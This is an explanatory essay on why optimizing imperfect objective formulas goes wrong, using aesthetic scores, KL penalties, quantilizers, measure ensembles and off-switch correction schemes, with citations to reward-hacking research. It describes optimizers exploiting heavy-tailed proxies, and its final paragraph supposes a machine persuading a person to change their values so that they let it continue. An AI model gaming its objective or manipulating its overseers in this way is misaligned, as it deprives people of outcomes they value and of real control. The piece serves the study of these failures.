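If scores follow a bell curve, raising the average by s standard deviations requires a KL divergence of at least s²/2. A rise of 10 standard deviations requires at least 50, and a rise of 100 requires at least 5,000, so the required divergence grows faster than the gain in score.

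Some scores are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that enormous values are rare but far more common than on a bell curve. Gunzenhäuser's ratio, which rises without limit as a picture approaches a blank sheet, can behave this way. Suppose a program normally chooses the share of black pixels at random, anywhere from 0 to 100 percent. About one in 7,700 of its pictures will have a ratio above 1,000, and about one in 95,000 will have a ratio above 10,000, so a score ten times as high is only about twelve times as rare.

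An optimizer can exploit this by replacing a few ordinary pictures with nearly blank ones.

| Share of pictures replaced | Ratio of the replacements | KL divergence | Increase in average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Above 10,000 | 0.06 | At least 100 |
| 0.1% | Above 1 million | 0.008 | At least 1,000 |
| 0.01% | Above 100 million | 0.001 | At least 10,000 |

(The last row needs pictures with several billion pixels.) In each successive row of the table, the program stays closer to its normal behavior, but its average score is higher. A strict cap on the divergence would therefore keep nearly all the pictures ordinary, but the rise in the score would be entirely error. That is mostly harmless for pictures, but not for a machine that could do lasting damage with one rare action.

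A fixed penalty per unit of divergence does worse. Drawing only pictures with ratios above a million produces a divergence of about 16. Unless the designer subtracts tens of thousands of points per unit, the program scores higher by drawing only blank-looking sheets.

Machado and Cardoso's ratio also has no upper limit, so it might have the same problem. Compression progress is more likely to have it. A device that encrypts a thousand times as much data is hardly more complicated to build, so its reward can grow much faster than its rarity. By contrast, the image scorer HPS-v2.1 is a cosine, so it can never exceed 1. An upper limit rules out this failure, but a weak penalty can still let a glossy style take over.

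### How much a designer would have to specify

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information a safe formula must contain. In their model, the danger comes from competence. They point out that a humanoid robot with random controls falls over, whereas a superintelligent robot with a random goal might rearrange the world to achieve it.

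The simplest version of their argument makes these assumptions:

- Every outcome is either good or worthless, and knowing about one outcome reveals nothing about the others.
- Only some outcomes turn out to be attainable, and the designer has to fix the formula before learning which.
- The machine picks the attainable outcome with the highest score.

The information the designer must supply is then at least

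(1 / a) × KL(success rate wanted, success rate by luck)

where a is the chance that any particular outcome is attainable. Suppose one outcome in a thousand is good and the designer wants a good result half the time. The KL term is about 4 bits. If each outcome has a one-in-a-billion chance of being attainable, the formula needs at least 4 billion bits. A rating from 1 to 10 supplies at most 3.3 bits, so the designer would need at least 1.2 billion ratings.

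For beauty, the first assumption is too pessimistic. Neural networks can predict people's average ratings of photographs the networks haven't seen, so each rating is evidence about other pictures. Marklund and colleagues also analyze groups of outcomes that have the same value, and argue that grouping may not help much because similar outcomes tend to be attainable in the same circumstances.

The second assumption depends on the task. An image generator can produce almost any picture, so a is close to 1 and the requirement falls to about 4 bits. The theorem therefore gives little reason to worry about a program that must find one beautiful picture. It gives more reason to worry about a program that plans someone's whole life, since nobody can list in advance which lives will be possible.

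### Stopping early

The simplest way to use an imperfect measure is to stop before maximizing it. Marklund and colleagues prove what they call Goldilocks' Law, which says that if some default strategies are better than others, then however little information the designer can supply, optimizing some formula to a limited degree will do better than acting without information.

The theorem doesn't determine where to stop. In the example of the ten free hours, a program that starts from two hours of familiar pleasure should stop at five, and one that starts from five should change nothing. The score rises steadily in both cases, so someone has to check what the person actually values along the way.

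Those checks may also come too late. Skalse and colleagues describe experiments in which true performance rose with the proxy, then suddenly collapsed while the proxy kept rising. And stopping early gives up whatever the machine could have achieved by searching further.

### Settling for a good score

A *satisficer* accepts any outcome that scores above a threshold, so it doesn't have to find the highest score. But the degenerate optimum also scores above the threshold, and nothing prevents the satisficer from choosing it.

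Marklund and colleagues cite a more careful proposal, Jessica Taylor's *quantilizer* (2016). It ranks what a normal process would produce and picks at random from the top few percent. Suppose the normal process draws from a thousand photographs, in the same proportions as A to H in the invented table, plus the red square. The top 10 percent is then the red square and 99 pictures like Photo H.

| Method | Average liking |
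|---|---|
| Pick any picture at random | 4.9 |
| Pick the highest saturation | 1 |
| Pick at random from the top 10% | 7.9 |

Picking from the top 10 percent can make any outcome at most about ten times as likely as it normally is. A disaster that normally has a one-in-a-million chance would then have a chance of at most one in 100,000. The method uses only the ranking of scores, not their size, so the extreme scores that heavy tails produce give no extra advantage.

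The measure still has to be right about ordinary outcomes. If a quantilizer used Gunzenhäuser's ratio with the random drawing program, every picture in its top 1 percent would be at least 99.5 percent one color. The method also can't produce anything much better than the best the normal process already produces. A machine that used the method to choose every step of a long plan would multiply the risk at each step.

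### Using several measures

A designer who doesn't know which formula is right can use several. How the program combines them matters, as this example with three invented measures shows.

| | Measure 1 | Measure 2 | Measure 3 | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good photograph | 7 | 6 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| Nearly blank sheet | 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 334 | 1 |

A program that maximizes the average of the three measures will return the blank sheet, because one measure is heavy-tailed and outweighs the other two. Maximizing the lowest score avoids this, but a single bad measure can then rule out excellent pictures. Neither method helps if all the measures leave out the same thing. For example, if three formulas for pleasure all ignore boredom, each will give its highest score to the best experience continued forever.

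Uncertainty is more useful if it leads the machine to ask questions. Marklund and colleagues suggest letting it ask the designer about outcomes it is unsure of and update its formula as it goes. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves, under its assumptions, that a proxy corrected with feedback is not hackable in the sense of Laidlaw and colleagues. That guarantees results at least as good as the normal behavior, but not necessarily the best possible. The feedback also has to reflect what people value, which a thumbs-up given just after a flattering answer may not do.

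### Leaving choices with people

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyze a machine that lets a person change its formula or switch it off at regular intervals. These controls alone guarantee very little, because if the machine can destroy a large amount of something valuable for a tiny gain in its score, the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately.

The result improves if the machine never wastes resources and works slowly enough for the person to react. The person should then put into the formula the features they would currently gain most from increasing. Someone with two hours of familiar pleasure and eight hours of something new gains most from more familiar pleasure, so they ask for that. At five hours of each, increasing either would help equally, and they tell the machine to stop.

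Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that repeated updates lead to the best possible outcome if the machine can also hold everything outside the formula constant. They further assume conditions such as diminishing returns from each feature. Holding everything else constant is difficult in practice, because the designer may not know what else matters.

The proof also assumes that people know what they value at each step, that their values don't change, and that the machine doesn't interfere with their decisions. Services that learn from people can violate all three assumptions. In the example, the machine could keep adding hours of familiar pleasure by persuading the person that new things weren't worth the trouble, so that the person would tell it to continue at the next update.
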